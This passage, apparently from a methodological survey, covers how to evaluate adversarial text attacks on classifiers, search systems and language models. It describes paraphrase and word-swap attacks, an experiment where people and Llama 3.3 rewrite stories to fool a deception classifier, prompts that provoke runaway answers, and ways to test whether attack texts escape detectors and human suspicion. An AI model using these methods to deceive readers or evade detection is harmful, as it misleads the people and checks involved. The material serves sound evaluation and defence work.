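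The KL penalty evidently did not prevent this, perhaps partly because Roth and colleagues divide it by the length of the text. If an inserted phone number is 22,000 times less likely under the original paraphraser than under the trained one, it adds 1.0 to the per-token average in a ten-token sentence but only 0.3 in a sentence of 32 tokens, the longest they used.

Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, also trained a paraphraser with a KL penalty, but rewarded meaning instead of requiring it:

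$$r = 0.5\,(1 - p) + 0.5\,MI$$

Here $p$ is the victim's probability for the correct label, and $MI$, for mutual implication, measures another model's confidence that each text follows from the other. Kassem and Saad chose this measure because an ordinary similarity score rated "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as nearly the same. The weighting still lets the rewriter change the meaning a lot. Cutting $p$ from 0.95 to 0.05 adds 0.45 to the reward, which offsets a fall in $MI$ from 1.0 to 0.1. They therefore discarded texts with an $MI$ below 0.5 after training.

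They added the remaining texts to the victims' training data under the original labels. This improved accuracy on ordinary test data in 19 of 23 comparisons, while SCPN's paraphrases improved it in only three. Accuracy would probably have fallen if many of the labels had been wrong, so this is indirect evidence that most of the texts were valid.

Other attacks have no such penalty. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, trained a small part of BERT to propose replacement words, rewarding it for fooling the victim and for keeping the sentence similar to the original. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the attack cut classifiers' accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries. In the paper's first example, the victim changed its answer after the attack replaced the full stop after "people" with a "g", producing "peopleg", an error any reader would see. The missing penalty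 may not be the only cause, because this attack replaces individual tokens and cannot rephrase a sentence.

### People and a model attempt the same attack

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave people and a language model the same rewriting task. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. The target was a classifier trained on Hippocorpus to sort short personal stories into true and invented ones. In that collection, some writers describe a memorable event from their own lives, and others make up a story from a summary of someone else's. The classifier correctly classified 78% of unseen stories.

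The attacks used 262 stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Each attack sequence went as follows.

1. The attacker received one story, the classifier's label and its confidence. The task was to reverse the label while preserving the meaning, writing natural and grammatical English, and staying within 20 words of the original length.
2. After each rewrite, the attacker saw the classifier's new label and confidence.
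3. The sequence ended when the label changed or after ten rewrites.

The researchers collected one sequence from each of 330 people and 330 sequences from Llama 3.3, the most effective of three open models they had tried. They excluded 37 people who failed attention checks and 52 model sequences with a rewrite that was too short.

A separate group of 349 people then checked whether the rewrites had kept the original meaning. They rated, from 1 to 5, how realistically each text followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. The originals averaged 3.56, the model's rewrites 3.66 and the human rewrites 3.15, so by this measure the model preserved meaning better than people did. The researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, which left 223 human rewrites and 278 from the model.

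| Task | People succeeded (%) | Llama 3.3 succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story read as true | 52.7 | 90.6 |
| Make a true story read as invented | 52.2 | 4.2 |
| Both tasks combined | 52.5 | 54.0 |

The two attackers' combined success rates, calculated from the study's counts, are almost equal, but Llama made only five of 118 true stories read as invented. Reporting only the combined rates would have made the attackers look equally good.

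The researchers correctly predicted that people would do better with true stories. They also expected people to need fewer attempts overall than the model, but people needed 46% more to reach their best result. Finally, they wrongly predicted that both kinds of attack would reduce the classifier to guessing. The probability that it ranked a random true story above a random invented one, which would be 0.5 if it were guessing, fell from 0.86 to 0.59 after the human attacks and to 0.77 after the model's.

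To measure the effect of rewriting alone, the researchers had Llama paraphrase the same stories without mentioning truth or lies. These paraphrases made 35.4% of the invented stories read as true, about two-thirds of the 53.8% success rate of Llama's first attempts at the attack. For true stories, paraphrasing succeeded in 0.8% of cases and the first attempts in none.

Plain paraphrasing lowered the classifier's confidence by 32 points on invented stories but by only 1 point on true ones. The tendency of high scores to fall somewhat after any change therefore cannot explain the asymmetry, even though all the stories started with high scores.

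One measure of the rewrites' wording adds up sensory details, references to time and place, and emotional words, then subtracts words about thinking. Psychologists expect true accounts to score higher. People raised the score by 0.8 points when rewriting a story to seem true and lowered it by 3.0 when rewriting it to seem invented. Llama raised it in both cases, by 2.3 and 2.6 points. Llama also raised the reading level by seven school grades in one task, where people raised it by four, and by nine in the other, where people raised it by two.

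This study has an unusual advantage in validity because changing a story's tone cannot change its correct label. The label marks whether the story is true, which depends on what happened to the writer. An invented detail could still change the label, and a three-sentence summary is too short to reveal most such details.

The raters did not judge naturalness, so the study doesn't show whether readers would have suspected either set of rewrites. The human success rates apply only to rewrites that passed the check on meaning. Reading "as true" here means resembling the true stories in one collection. On four other collections of truthful and deceptive texts, the same classifier did only slightly better than guessing.

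### Does a model's style limit the attacks it can find?

Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and honest leaves them with a poor grasp of how deceptive language differs from truthful language. A simpler explanation is that Llama has a habitual style that this classifier associates with true stories, so every rewrite makes the text look more truthful to the classifier, regardless of the instructions. For one story about breakfast with a niece, a person's rewrite ran sentences together with commas and missed some capital letters, while Llama's was tidy and ended with a perfect day and "lasting memories".

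Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 had the same bias, but it was weaker. Llama lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct label by an average of 60 points on invented stories and 10 on true ones. The drops were 46 and 10 points for Gemma 4, and 35 and 17 for Qwen 3. Choosing the most effective attacker overall therefore meant accepting the strongest bias.

The naturalness guarantee also depends on the model's habitual style, and is strongest where the model's ordinary prose already fools the victim. Llama's first attempts succeeded on 53.8% of invented stories. By the selection bound derived earlier, keeping only successes at that rate can at most roughly double the share of unnatural text. A 4.2% success rate over up to ten attempts is about 0.4% per attempt, and at that rate the share could in theory rise more than 200-fold.

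The limit is probably not absolute, since the prompts included no examples of invented stories and Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. Samples of a particular person's writing could also be added to the prompt to get text in that person's style, which this experiment did not test. Reinforcement learning can also change a model's behavior a lot, as Roth and colleagues' increase from 11% to 88% shows, although many of the resulting texts were invalid.

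The main risk for testers is mistaking a weak attack for a robust classifier. Judged by Llama's 4.2% success rate alone, this classifier would seem to rarely mistake a rewritten true story for an invented one, but about half of people's rewrites caused that mistake. Testers should report results separately for each direction of error, and preferably for more than one source of rewrites. About 85% of the claims in the fact-checking study were false, so its overall rates mostly describe false claims that passed as true.

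### Borrowing text that people wrote

An attack that reuses existing human writing avoids a language model's style. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this against search systems that turn queries and documents into vectors and return the documents closest to the query. It appends a document on the query's topic to one that ranks poorly, then swaps synonyms to bring the combined text closer to the query. The attacker can't see inside the search system, so they use a substitute model trained on the system's rankings to guide the swaps.

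Among documents that had ranked below the top 1,000, the attack brought 34.9% into the top ten, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method. Appending text without swapping synonyms brought 4.5% into the top ten, and swapping synonyms without appending text brought 15.6%.

It is debatable how many of these are errors by the search system, because a page that now contains a second document about the query's subject has become more relevant to the query. People wrote most of the words, but the synonym swaps bring back the problems of word replacement, and a reader who reaches the point where the two documents join may wonder why the subject has changed. The evidence on naturalness is limited. GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of 32 examples at 3.77 out of 5, about the same as the best earlier method (3.81), and the comparison included no human readers or untouched documents. Wei and colleagues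 say that their attack does not need to be imperceptible.

### Drawing test inputs from a diffusion model

The source of the text can also change a test's result when nobody is trying to deceive a reader. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a prompt makes a language model produce a runaway answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes time and money.

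An earlier method, RareTrap, draws a list of random numbers, multiplies it by a fixed random matrix and replaces each resulting vector with the nearest token. This produces strings of rare characters from several scripts. The new version uses the same search procedure but passes the random numbers to Cola-DLM, a diffusion language model.

That procedure breaks a rare event into more common ones. It tries 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest answers and searches for new prompts near those. If it does this twice and 20% of the third group then reach the limit, the estimated probability is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2$, or 0.2%.

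The estimates changed substantially for most of the ten models. The table shows six of them.

| Model tested | Runaway answers, random strings (%) | Runaway answers, diffusion text (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 11 times higher |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8 | 11.5 | 6 times higher |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39 | 0.20 | about half |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3 | 0.46 | about a third |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0 | 1.2 | 14 times lower |
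| Mistral-7B | 9.0 | 0.21 | 43 times lower |

With random strings, GPT-5.4 seemed about 39 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce a runaway answer, but with diffusion text it was only about 1.3 times as likely. The type of test text would therefore matter to someone using these results to choose between the models.

A failure rate is always an average over some source of inputs. If $D(x)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$, the rate is

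$$P_D(\text{failure}) = \sum_x D(x)\,P(\text{failure} \mid x)$$

Changing $D$ changes the answer even if the model under test stays the same. A security tester looking for any damaging prompt may not mind where it comes from, but a company that wants to know how often its customers will run into the problem needs prompts like the ones those customers write.

The diffusion text was much closer to real user prompts than the random strings were, but still not very close. Among prompts that caused runaway answers, the median perplexity per character was between 3,000 and 7 million for random strings and between 3 and 5 for diffusion text, compared with 1.9 for real user prompts. A filter set to flag 1% of real prompts still flagged 67.9% of the successful diffusion prompts, which contained invented product names, misused terms and sentences that broke off in the middle. The researchers did not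 ask people to judge these prompts.

Selection did not make the prompts less natural here, although it can in the worst case. For four of the six models with enough data, the prompts that caused runaway answers had clearly lower perplexity than ordinary draws from Cola-DLM. For the other two, the perplexities were similar.

Naturalness may not explain the whole shift in the estimates. The diffusion prompts were in English and had about five times as many characters as the random strings, and the figures for random strings came from a single published run. Al-Lawati and colleagues also note that their estimates describe Cola-DLM's generic text, not the requests that a deployed model receives. To estimate behavior on those requests, a tester would do better to start from a sample of real prompts, if available, and extend it with generated text.

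## Automatic checks for naturalness and for the true label

Automatic checks can screen thousands of texts before anyone pays a reader to judge them, and most papers on text attacks report several such checks. Perplexity usually comes first because computing it takes only one pass through a language model.

### Perplexity needs an outside scorer

Perplexity is weak evidence of naturalness when the scoring model resembles the model that wrote the text. If texts come from a source $q$ and a model $s$ scores them, the average negative log-probability is

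$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[-\log s(x)] = H(q) + D_{KL}(q\,\|\,s)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied the source's writing is, and the KL divergence measures how far the source's distribution is from the scoring model's. When a generator scores its own draws, the KL divergence is zero, whether or not the draws resemble human writing. For example, a model that overuses "captivating" also assigns the word high probability, so its score doesn't penalise the overuse. The entropy term favours bland writing, because a source that repeats the same few safe sentences has low entropy.

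The scoring model should therefore come from another developer, and the attack should not have used it to propose, filter or reward text. Wei and colleagues report a perplexity of 61.3 for SentAttack and 58.1 for the best earlier method, but they don't name the scoring model, so readers can't check whether it was independent. Even an unrelated model only partly solves the problem, because most language models are trained on much the same web text.

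Very low perplexity can also be a sign of unnatural text. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, a comparison from 2023, found that ChatGPT's answers clustered at low perplexities, while human answers had a long tail of high ones. An evaluator should compare whole distributions of perplexity for this reason. One way is to sort untouched texts into ten equal groups by perplexity and count how many attack texts fall within each group's range. About a tenth of the texts from a natural source would fall in each range. If the attack texts all fall in the middle groups, their perplexities vary less than those of human writing, even if the median is the same.

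The choice of statistical test matters for the same reason. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) compared samples from two distributions with the same centre and spread but different shapes. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares average ranks, did worst, and the Kuiper test, which compares the full distributions, did best.

Length and punctuation also affect perplexity. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, scored 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles with GPT-2. Two sentences about Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188 separately, but 61 when joined. Repeating the last ten tokens of every passage cut the average perplexity from 412 to 36. In a slightly larger set, deleting the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280. The average of 412 had a standard deviation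 of 3,546, so a few extreme passages dominated it. Medians are safer, and the texts in a comparison should have similar lengths.

Xu and colleagues, who tested TextFooler and HotFlip on Yelp reviews, corrected for length by dividing each text's log-probability by $((5+|s|)/6)^{0.8}$, where $|s|$ is the text's length. They scored only texts that had fooled the victim, because a failed attack that leaves a text unchanged would get a perfect score. The corrected score usually agreed with readers, but in one test, texts from an attack called DeepFool scored slightly better on average than the originals. Those texts shared almost no phrases with the originals, and Xu and colleagues describe them as incoherent.

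### Grammar and similarity scores

Grammar checkers miss many problems that readers notice, and their error counts are hard to interpret without a count for the original text. Two grammar tools found 127 errors in 32 SentAttack documents, about four per document, and 138 in the output of the best earlier method. Wei and colleagues give no figure for the untouched documents, which may have just as many errors. Too few errors can also make a text look machine-written. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found that typos were one of the clearer signs that a person rather than GPT-5 had written an answer.

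Some similarity scores match human judgement better than others. In Xu and colleagues' strongest attacks on short Yelp reviews, raters called 74% of TextFooler's outputs good paraphrases and 81% of HotFlip's outputs bad ones. The BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with the originals, were 88.5 for TextFooler and 80.0 for HotFlip. The cosine similarity of sentence vectors reflected the difference in ratings much better, at 84 for TextFooler and 38 for HotFlip (the maximum is 100).

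If the attack used a similarity model as a filter, the evaluator should use a different one, since the search may have exploited the first model's mistakes.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a large language model to rate fluency or naturalness, and some recent comparisons with human ratings are encouraging. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of translations correlated at 0.73 or higher with native speakers' ratings in all five languages tested. The correlations for two standard automatic metrics were between 0.27 and 0.62, and human annotators typically correlate at 0.48 with one another on this kind of rating. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 with human fluency ratings on 100 model outputs. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026)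 found adequate agreement with people on fluency, but less on whether a text followed its instructions.

Other results are much worse. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) covers 1,600 summaries, 86% of which had a median expert rating of 5 out of 5 for fluency. Gemma 3 matched the expert rating for only 13% of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 for 25%, mostly because the models' ratings were lower. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would have matched 86%. The two models' rank correlations with the expert ratings were 0.25 and 0.30. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, language models gave total scores between 40 and 100 to one group of texts that people scored below 20.

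The range of quality among the texts may explain part of the disagreement. Texts are easier to rank consistently when some are broken and others are good than when nearly all are fluent. Attacks built on modern language models produce mostly fluent text, so a judge that reliably separates gibberish from prose may still be poor at separating altered reviews from genuine ones. Evaluators need to check the judge against people on the kind of text they are testing.

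LLM judges can also be biased towards predictable text, as perplexity is. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more than experts did. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges scored such text too highly whether or not they had written it, which could explain why models seem to prefer their own output.

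The size of that preference is disputed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found some of it even among the lowest-perplexity texts, so predictability may not be the only cause. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6% of the measured preference to judges' uncertainty on hard cases. Using a judge from a different model family than the generator takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the bias turns out to be small.

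The wording of the judge's instructions can also change its verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tried two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, 20 times each, and the majority verdict changed on several of the questions. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores moved when researchers reordered the scoring rules or relabelled the points on the scale. Agreement with people under one prompt therefore doesn't show that a reworded prompt would give the same result, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out.

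Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) provide an extreme case in *SilentStriker*. Their attack flips bits in the memory that holds a language model, so they graded the damaged model's output rather than an altered input. They told GPT-4o to be "as generous as possible" and to give 60 to 80 points out of 100 even to meaningless text, as long as some words were recognisable. On a set of maths problems, the attack cut Llama 3.1's accuracy from 65.7% to 7.6%, but its naturalness score fell only from 66 to 63. Meaningless text could get either score, so the scores can't show that the output was natural before or after the attack. The paper also reports perplexity, but this measures how well the damaged model predicts Wikipedia text, not how natural its own answers are.

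A fairer test would ask the judge the same question that readers will answer, mix in untouched texts without identifying them, and repeat the run with at least two wordings of the question. The useful result is the difference in scores between attacked and untouched texts, which stays correct even if the judge scores every text one point too low.

### Training a detector to find differences

Perplexity, grammar and similarity scores each measure one chosen quality, while a classifier two-sample test checks for any difference a detector can learn. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the general method. The version below adapts it to text attacks by adding a coin toss and a stricter split.

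1. Take the source texts on which the attack succeeded. For each, toss a coin to decide whether the attacked or the untouched version goes into the test. This balances topics and keeps two versions of the same text from both appearing.
2. Divide the texts into a training set and a held-out set. Keep all texts by one author, or about one product, in the same set.
3. Train a detector on the training set to tell attacked texts from untouched ones.
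4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance.

If there is no difference, accuracy on $n$ held-out texts varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 400 texts this is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 54% is significant at the 5% level.

A small test can easily miss a real difference. If the detector's true accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}+\epsilon$, Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the chance of a significant result at this level is approximately

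$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - 0.82}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the number of held-out texts needed for an 80% chance.

| Detector's true accuracy | Held-out texts needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 620 |
| 52% | about 3,900 |

With only 100 held-out texts, a detector with a true accuracy of 55% would give a significant result only about a quarter of the time.

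An accuracy near 50% therefore means that this detector, with this much data, failed to find a difference. It doesn't prove that none exists. According to *Extreme classification* (2026), when there are equal numbers of each kind of text, the best possible detector has an accuracy of exactly $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}TV$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance defined earlier. No real detector can do better, so apart from sampling error, an accuracy of 75% shows that the distance is at least 0.5, while an accuracy of 50% shows only that it is at least zero, which is true of any two sources.

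Counting right and wrong answers also ignores the detector's confidence. In simulations, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found that accuracy-based tests detected differences less often than dedicated statistical tests. An evaluator can recover some of the lost statistical power by comparing the detector's confidence scores on the two groups.

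### Making the detector test demanding

A good starting point is to fine-tune a pretrained language model on several thousand texts. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to separate human social media replies from those of nine language models. For the platform X, they had 5,000 human replies to imitate, so each detector probably had about 10,000 texts for training and testing. With standard prompting, accuracy averaged over three runs never fell below 85%. After they tried to make the output more human-like, accuracy was still 70% to 80%.

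More flexible detectors can find subtler patterns, but they need more training data, which leaves fewer texts for the test. A few thousand training texts and at least 600 held-out ones seem a reasonable minimum for claiming that an attack's output is indistinguishable from ordinary text. A second detector of a different kind, such as a current language model that has seen examples of both groups, is also worth running. Some of the models that were harder for Pagan and colleagues' BERT detector to catch still differed from people on an especially large number of topics and emotions. If the attack chose its texts to evade one detector, the evaluator needs one that the attack didn't use.

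A detector may succeed for reasons that have little to do with odd wording. Word counts, hashtags and emoji were among the most useful features in a separate detector that Pagan and colleagues built. To check for this, an evaluator can train a simple detector on length, punctuation and topic alone. If it reaches 68% and the full detector reaches 70%, wording adds little. Repeating the test on texts matched for length and topic better isolates the effect of wording. The unmatched result still matters because readers might notice, for example, that the attacked reviews are 50% longer than the genuine ones.

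Two further controls show whether the test works. The detector's accuracy should be about 50% when it compares two random groups of untouched texts, and clearly higher when it compares untouched texts with texts that contain a known flaw, such as one TextFooler swap each. If the detector can't find the known flaw, an accuracy of 50% on the new attack is very little evidence that the attack is natural.

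The detector should not have access to the victim model, because the victim's errors are a clue that ordinary readers don't have. The detector in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses such a clue. It masks each word in turn, fills the gap with RoBERTa's three best suggestions, and measures how often the victim keeps its answer. It reached up to 98.4% accuracy on sets of 500 untouched and 500 attacked texts.

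The researchers interpret this as a sign that attacked texts lie outside ordinary language. But they also explain that TextFooler's texts are easy to detect because they are close to the victim model's decision boundary, where a small change restores the original label. This detector could also flag a perfectly natural review that the victim model classifies with low confidence. The detector's accuracy is therefore poor evidence about naturalness, though it may be a good defence.

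A detector can find differences that people miss, even without access to the victim. In experiments with short answers about stories, Zhao and colleagues found that a simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. People asked to pick the human answer from a pair did only slightly better than chance. The detector's result matters more if the text has to match what customers write, and the human result matters more if it has to convince a reader.

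### Checking the true label

As the microphone example showed, none of these checks can establish that an attack has made the victim err. Xu and colleagues argue that only people can decide whether the true label is unchanged, and they point out that attacks become easy without this check. For example, if the question asks for a year, an attacker could just change a number in the passage.

Suppose an attack makes 1,000 attempts and changes the victim's answer in 400, for a reported success rate of 40%. People then label a random 100 of the 400 texts. They give 60 the original label and 25 a different one, and can't decide about the other 15. The estimated rate of valid successes is 60% of 40%, or 24%, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points.

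If those proportions hold for all 400, about 100 attempts changed the true label. A perfect classifier would also change its answer on those texts, so the attack would appear to succeed against it 10% of the time. The usual count also misses some real errors, because it records a failed attack when a rewrite reverses the true label and the victim wrongly keeps its old answer.

In their label check, Xu and colleagues showed workers only the altered text, so that they couldn't copy the original's label, and let them answer "positive", "negative" or "cannot tell". Test questions with known answers screened out careless workers. On 50 unaltered reviews, used as a baseline, 86% of answers matched the official label. For HotFlip's texts, 44% matched and 40% were the opposite when the attack had barely reduced the victim's accuracy. For a stronger version of the attack, 57% matched and 27% were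 the opposite. This fits the earlier calculation that invalid texts make up a larger share when real successes are rare, although with only 50 texts in each group the difference could be due to chance.

Labellers should also not see the victim's prediction, and they need the same definition of each label that the victim learned.

Sometimes an independent procedure can replace human labels. A program can check whether a translation has dropped a verb, and records of what happened can show whether a story is true. A second classifier is a poor substitute because a text whose true label has changed can be mistaken for a successful attack, as with CAT-Gen's transfer results.

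A large language model can help with labelling if it is neither the victim nor a model that the attack used to write or filter text. Agreement with people on ordinary reviews doesn't show that the model labels attacked texts reliably, since those texts may confuse it in the same way as the victim. People should therefore label a random sample of the successful attacks, including some that the model accepted and some that it rejected. The evaluator can then estimate how often the model wrongly accepts or rejects a text, and correct the reported success rate.

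## A human study that could show naturalness was achieved

Automatic checks can reveal that an attack's texts are unnatural, but only a human study can show whether readers accept them. Many of the human studies described so far compared attacks only with one another, or collected too few judgements to rule out a moderate rise in suspicion. A study can support a claim of naturalness only if the claim is precise, the comparison texts are suitable and there are enough judgements.

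### Stating the claim and sampling the texts

A testable claim of naturalness specifies the readers, the kind of text and the largest acceptable difference between attacked and untouched text. "The attack produces natural text" is too vague, but a study could test the claim that people who regularly read online film reviews suspect the attack's reviews at most five percentage points more often than untouched reviews from the same site. Researchers should write the claim down before they collect any ratings, ideally in a public registration.

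The readers should resemble the people who would normally see the text. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 readers and found that people with professional-level English suspected 64.6% of the adversarial texts, compared with 55% to 57% for native speakers and people with limited English. Experience also matters. The five frequent users of language models mentioned earlier misjudged only one article in 300, so a result for casual readers doesn't cover moderators who see machine-written text all day.

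The study should use a random sample of all the attack texts that fooled the victim, including those that read badly. If researchers remove bad texts by hand, they are testing the attack plus their own editing. If the attack includes an automatic filter, the sample should come from the texts that pass it, and the rejected texts should count as failed attempts.

The comparison of people with Llama 3.3 shows how much exclusions can affect success rates. Pfründer and colleagues removed the lowest-rated human rewrites until a statistical measure, the Bayes factor, no longer strongly favoured a difference in meaning from the originals. This was a reasonable way to pick valid rewrites for studying strategies, but it could not show that people's rewrites generally keep their meaning, because the removals themselves weakened the evidence against that. Counting the 70 removed rewrites as failures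 lowers people's success rate from 52.5% to 40%, and counting the model's 52 excluded sequences as failures lowers its rate from 54.0% to 45%.

### Three groups of texts

If readers suspect attack texts more often than human writing, the attack may not be the cause. They may simply recognise a language model's usual style. To separate the two, the study needs three versions of each source text:

- the untouched text;
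- a plain rewrite, which the same generator produces without the attack goal;
- the attack text, which is the final version that fooled the victim.

The gap between untouched texts and plain rewrites measures the effect of the generator's style, and the gap between plain rewrites and attack texts measures how much attacking reduces naturalness. The invented figures below show why the distinction matters.

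| Texts | Suspected, attack A (%) | Suspected, attack B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 21 | 21 |
| Plain rewrites | 34 | 23 |
| Attack texts | 36 | 36 |

Both attacks raise suspicion by 15 points. Attack A needs a generator that writes more like the reviewers, since the attack goal adds only 2 points. Attack B already has a good generator, so its designer should look for the problem in the search or the selection.

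The plain rewrites should come from the same model as the attack texts, with the same settings and length limits. The model writes one per source text, and every rewrite stays in the study whether or not it fools the victim model. The equivalent for a word-swap attack is a text with the same number of words replaced by random choices from the attack's candidate lists, and for an attack that borrows human writing, it is a random text from the same collection.

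Pfründer and colleagues used plain paraphrases from Llama as this kind of control, but for success rather than naturalness. They compared the paraphrases only with the attack's first attempts, so they didn't measure the effect of later rounds. A study of naturalness should use the attack's final output, because that is what readers would see.

All three groups should use only the sources on which the attack succeeded. Otherwise, if an attack works mainly on strangely written reviews, researchers would mistake the strangeness of those reviews for an effect of the attack. Formatting can also reveal which group a text belongs to. Some film-review datasets are entirely in lower case, while a language model usually restores the capitals, so researchers should start from the reviews as people posted them.

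### What readers see and what they are asked

Neither the readers nor the staff who screen their answers should know which group a text belongs to. Each reader should see texts from all three groups but only one version of any source, which can be arranged by rotation. For the first review, one third of the readers see the untouched original, another third see the plain rewrite and the rest see the attack version. The assignment shifts by one for each subsequent review.

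Tonni and colleagues applied a similar rule to each batch of 50 sentences, so no batch contained two versions of the same sentence. But workers could take as many batches as they liked and could see two versions in different batches, so a new study should use software to enforce the rule for each reader.

For modern attacks, the earlier choice between "written by a human" and "computer-altered" should become three answers: a person wrote the text, a person wrote it and a program altered it, or a program wrote it. The last two count as suspicion. Researchers should test the question's wording on a small pilot group and then keep it fixed, since changing it midway would make the answers hard to combine.

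The instructions also affect what the study measures. Tonni and colleagues told readers that an algorithm had altered some sentences to fool another computer system. Someone who opens a phishing email gets no such warning and may be less alert. To measure unprompted suspicion, researchers could first ask an ordinary question, such as whether the reader would trust a review, and then ask who wrote it. This works properly only for each reader's first text, because being asked who wrote it makes the reader more suspicious of the rest.

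### Lessons from a graded survey

In the survey behind their suspicion filter, Tonni and colleagues had readers rate 3,015 film-review sentences from 1 (human) to 5 (computer-altered). The sentences included equal numbers of originals and outputs from four attacks. The last two columns of the table show how the results change with the cut-off for calling a rating suspicious.

| Texts | Mean rating | Suspected if 4 or 5 counts (%) | Suspected if 2 to 5 counts (%) |
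|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 2.05 | 17 | 61 |
| Alzantot's attack | 2.23 | 21 | 66 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21 | 65 |
| Pruthi's attack (typing errors) | 2.55 | 30 | 76 |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35 | 75 |

Depending on the cut-off, readers suspected either about a fifth or about two-thirds of TextFooler's texts. Tonni and colleagues consider the stricter cut-off implausible because only 27% of all altered texts count as suspicious under it, whereas the looser one gives a figure closer to the 60% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. But under the looser cut-off, 61% of untouched sentences also count as suspicious, compared with only 21% in that survey. Researchers should therefore fix the cut-off in advance and focus on the gap between groups. The gap between TextFooler's texts and untouched sentences is about 4 points under either cut-off.

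Readers often disagreed. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and they were unanimous on only 43. On 111 sentences, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least three points. Careless crowd workers were probably not the main cause, because three of the researchers' colleagues, all native speakers, disagreed slightly more on a smaller sample. One reader's rating of a particular text is therefore weak evidence, and a study needs many ratings to compare groups.

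Readers' ratings also changed with how common they believed altered text to be. In a second survey, the researchers told readers, correctly, that most of the sentences were computer-altered. The mean rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60 overall and from 2.05 to 2.42 for untouched sentences. The order of the attacks stayed the same, but the gap between BAE and untouched text shrank from 0.63 to 0.37. The second survey had roughly 150 ratings per group, so the smaller gap could be due to chance. Even so, researchers cannot safely compare suspicion rates from studies that give readers different information about the mix of texts.

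Automatic scores could not replace the human ratings. Tonni and colleagues compared readers' suspicion with 11 measures of similarity to the original, including BLEU and BERTScore. The strongest correlation was −0.14, so the best measure accounted for about 2% of the variation in suspicion.

The two surveys also ranked BAE and TextFooler in opposite orders. Dyrmishi and colleagues found BAE less suspicious (50.6% against 61.5%), while Tonni and colleagues found it clearly more suspicious and could not explain the reversal. The surveys sampled texts differently and used different questions and sources, so a ranking from one is weak evidence about how the attacks would compare elsewhere.

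### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of naturalness

A standard significance test assumes that two groups are the same and checks whether the data contradict this. If they don't, the groups may be alike or the study may have been too small. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against treating such a result as evidence that two methods are equivalent.

Small studies are common. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. If an attack raises suspicion from 21% to 31%, a study with 100 judgements per group would miss the difference about two times in three. The researchers could then report no significant difference from human writing.

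*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* reasons this way when it compares people with GeneticAttack. The estimated difference in loss of naturalness was 0.55 standard deviations in the algorithm's favour, with an interval from 1.22 in the algorithm's favour to 0.12 in people's. The paper disregards any difference whose interval contains zero, although this interval also contains very large differences.

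Whether a survey finds a significant difference between attacked and untouched text can depend on how many other groups it compares. Tonni and colleagues found no significant difference between the ratings of TextFooler's text and those of untouched text, with a p-value between 0.06 and 0.07 after correcting for all ten possible comparisons among five groups. Comparing only these two groups on the same ratings gives a p-value of about 0.008, calculated from the published counts as if all ratings were independent.

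Very large studies have the reverse problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, points out that with more than 11,000 trials even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. An attack could fail a test that large because readers suspected its texts half a percentage point more often than human writing.

### Testing whether suspicion rises too much

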